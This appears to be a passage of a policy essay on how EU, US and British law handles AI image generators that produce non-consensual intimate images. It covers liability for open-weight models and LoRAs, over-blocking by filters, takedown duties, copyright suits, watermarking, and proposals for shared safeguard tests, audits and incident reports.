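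The LoRA case is the most difficult because two developers contributed to the result. In Alexandersson's reading, someone who makes a LoRA to undress people becomes a provider too. It seems fair that the person who added the prohibited purpose should bear the main responsibility. But if uploaders are anonymous, an authority may be able to reach only the original laboratory and the site that hosts the file.

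The laboratory also has to correct misuse, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. The laboratory could publish a repaired version, take down the old one and ask hosting sites to remove harmful LoRAs. This allowance applies to corrections after release. Preventive measures must also be reasonable for the particular system, but the recital doesn't say that open release justifies weaker ones. A strict regulator could argue that a developer who gives up control at release has to do more beforehand.

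In a policy brief from the think tank Agora Digital Transformation, Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Legislators had already adopted the text when the brief appeared in October, so extending the ban would take a new law or, where the wording allows it, enforcement. The best argument for including open releases is that an exemption would reward developers for giving up control. A company that failed the test as a host could publish its weights instead, making the same model available without filters or account limits.

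However, a developer can't prevent every later change, and making it liable for all of them could end the release of capable open image models in Europe. AlgorithmWatch's warning to legislators about catching legitimate uses applies here too. The exclusion of significant technical modifications is a sensible compromise, but developers can't plan around it until they know whether loading a LoRA counts as one.

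### The risk to lawful pictures

A vague standard backed by large fines can lead providers to refuse too much. A provider risks a fine of €35 million or more if it lets through too many prohibited pictures, but only a customer's annoyance if it refuses a lawful medical illustration. An artist who works with nudity may then lose access to a tool even though all her pictures would be legal.

In recital 14, the European Union accepts that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but calls them justified and "closely tailored". It argues that the definition of intimate material is limited and that a provider whose system has another purpose needs only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

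This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't address how providers will apply it. Their filters can't detect consent, so they will block many pictures that the law allows.

A fixed maximum failure rate would make the law more predictable, but providers could stop improving once they reached it, and any single number would be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. It would be better for authorities to publish how they test a service and what results they have accepted, including the rate of wrongful refusals. Providers could then see that they aren't expected to block everything.

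### Removal duties in the United States and Britain

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The act doesn't require companies to prevent their image generators from producing these images, and the removal duty generally doesn't cover a private tool with no way to share images.

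Britain now has a 48-hour deadline as well, according to Shultz and colleagues, who criticise the EU for setting none. They also object that European rules depend on victims to find and report the pictures. A 48-hour rule doesn't solve that problem, since the 48 hours start only when someone complains. People can also copy a picture many times in that time.

Britain also goes beyond requiring removal. Making such a picture is already illegal there, and in December 2025 the government announced that it would also criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools. The effect on suppliers of image-editing software in Britain depends on whether that offence is in force and how it defines a nudification tool. A ban on only purpose-built tools would resemble the intended-purpose part of the EU rule and would not cover a general-purpose generator with weak filters.

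### Copyright suits

Pressure to prevent images of copyrighted characters comes mainly from the characters' owners. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a US federal court in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September. All three object to the use of their works in training and to pictures that show their characters. Disney and Universal argue that Midjourney could prevent such pictures, since it already blocks some violence and nudity.

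Copyright law applies a different test from Article 5. A US court first decides whether there was an unlawful copy and whether a defence such as fair use applies. Good safeguards don't excuse an infringing copy, although they may help to show that the infringement was not wilful. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with $30,000 in ordinary cases.

A provider with a failure rate of 0.1% could therefore satisfy a regulator under a rule like Article 5 and still lose a lawsuit over the pictures that get through. But the same pictures would be lawful if the provider had a license from the characters' owner. Lawsuits also protect film studios better than illustrators, who usually can't pay for years of litigation.

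### Marking pictures as AI-made

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to generated images so that software can detect them as AI-made. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm William Fry.

Marking an image doesn't prevent the harm, because a nude picture with a perfect watermark still humiliates the person it shows. According to the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about it, was "not nearly enough".

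A mark that identifies the generator can still help after a failure, because investigators know which provider to ask for records and the provider learns of a failure its filters missed. This works only if the mark survives. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, no single marking technique meets all the requirements. Anyone running an open model can also switch off marking that happens outside the weights.

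The three kinds of duty require different evidence:

| Duty | Who has it | When it takes effect | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | In the EU, the provider of the generator | Before anyone sees the picture | Failure rates for each way of using the service, and records of repairs |
| Remove | In the US, the platform that hosts the picture | After a valid request | Time to removal, and the share of copies found |
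| Mark | In the EU, the provider of the generator | When the system makes the picture | The share of pictures with a detectable mark, before and after common edits |

Providers have a clearer way to show that they meet the marking duty. The Commission and the European AI Board accept a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't adopt the code have to show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information, according to William Fry. A similar code for prevention could set out test methods and reporting formats, but it would need to require measured results, because a company that only promises to have filters has shown very little.

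### Turning claims into evidence

Shared tests would make results comparable. Researchers have already built some of the parts. A program by Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues compares erasure methods, and a prototype from AI Forensics checks Hugging Face tools for NCII. A test for photo editors would also need photographs of volunteers who have agreed to this use. The main objection is that providers would tune their filters to any test they can see. An independent body could keep most of the prompts secret and replace them regularly, but it would need funding to do this for years. Nobody could distribute a shared collection of CSAM, so that part of the test would have to rely on proxies or authorised laboratories.

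Authorities could also require providers to publish their failure rates. Tech Policy Press has published a call for model cards in child safety, and cards for complete services could use a similar format. They should give the number of tests, the failure rate on prohibited requests, the rate of wrongful refusals, and how the provider checked its judges. Companies may object that abusers could use the rates for each category to find the weakest safeguard. They could, but the rates wouldn't give them a prompt that defeats it, and a provider can delay publication until it has repaired a serious fault.

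Independent audits address the problem that companies choose what to disclose. Cinder's tests for Black Forest Labs involved outside experts, but the published account left out the absolute failure rates. An auditor should therefore have the right to publish the main figures without the provider's approval. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research, in which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing safeguards under agreed rules. Abusers could pose as researchers, but registration would reduce this risk, as long as the provider cannot veto researchers it dislikes. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law, so CSAM tests would still need a legal exception like the one proposed in Britain.

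Incident reports could show what the tests missed. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but many image generators are neither. Regulators could adapt the common format for AI incident reports that the OECD published in 2025. Amazon's million reports of possible CSAM apparently lacked enough detail to be useful. A useful report would include how users reached the prohibited content, how many images the system made and how long the provider took to fix the problem. It should leave out the images and the victims' names unless the authority needs them.

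Many companies that help people find nudification tools don't make image generators. Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. They found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, but 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which link to a nudification tool next to the member's biography or portrait. The operator of such a page may not provide an AI system and could therefore fall outside Article 5.

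Shultz and colleagues propose requiring app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check for such tools, and creating a "failure to prevent" liability on the British model. They presumably mean offences like the one in Britain's Bribery Act, which makes a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it can prove it had adequate procedures. Such liability gives a company a strong reason to keep evidence. They also want search engines to drop all results for a domain once authorities have seized it. Their own search still returned records from defunct domains for 26 of the members.

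The strongest objection is that these companies may cut off lawful businesses along with illegal ones. A payment provider can't easily test an image generator, and dropping every site with adult content costs it little. Under pressure from payment providers, Civitai removed harmless models of real people along with abusive ones. App stores can more easily tell the difference because they already review apps. Before listing an image editor, a store could run a standard test of whether the app will undress people, using photographs of volunteers. A developer whose app fails should receive the result and be able to appeal, since the store's classifier will make mistakes too.
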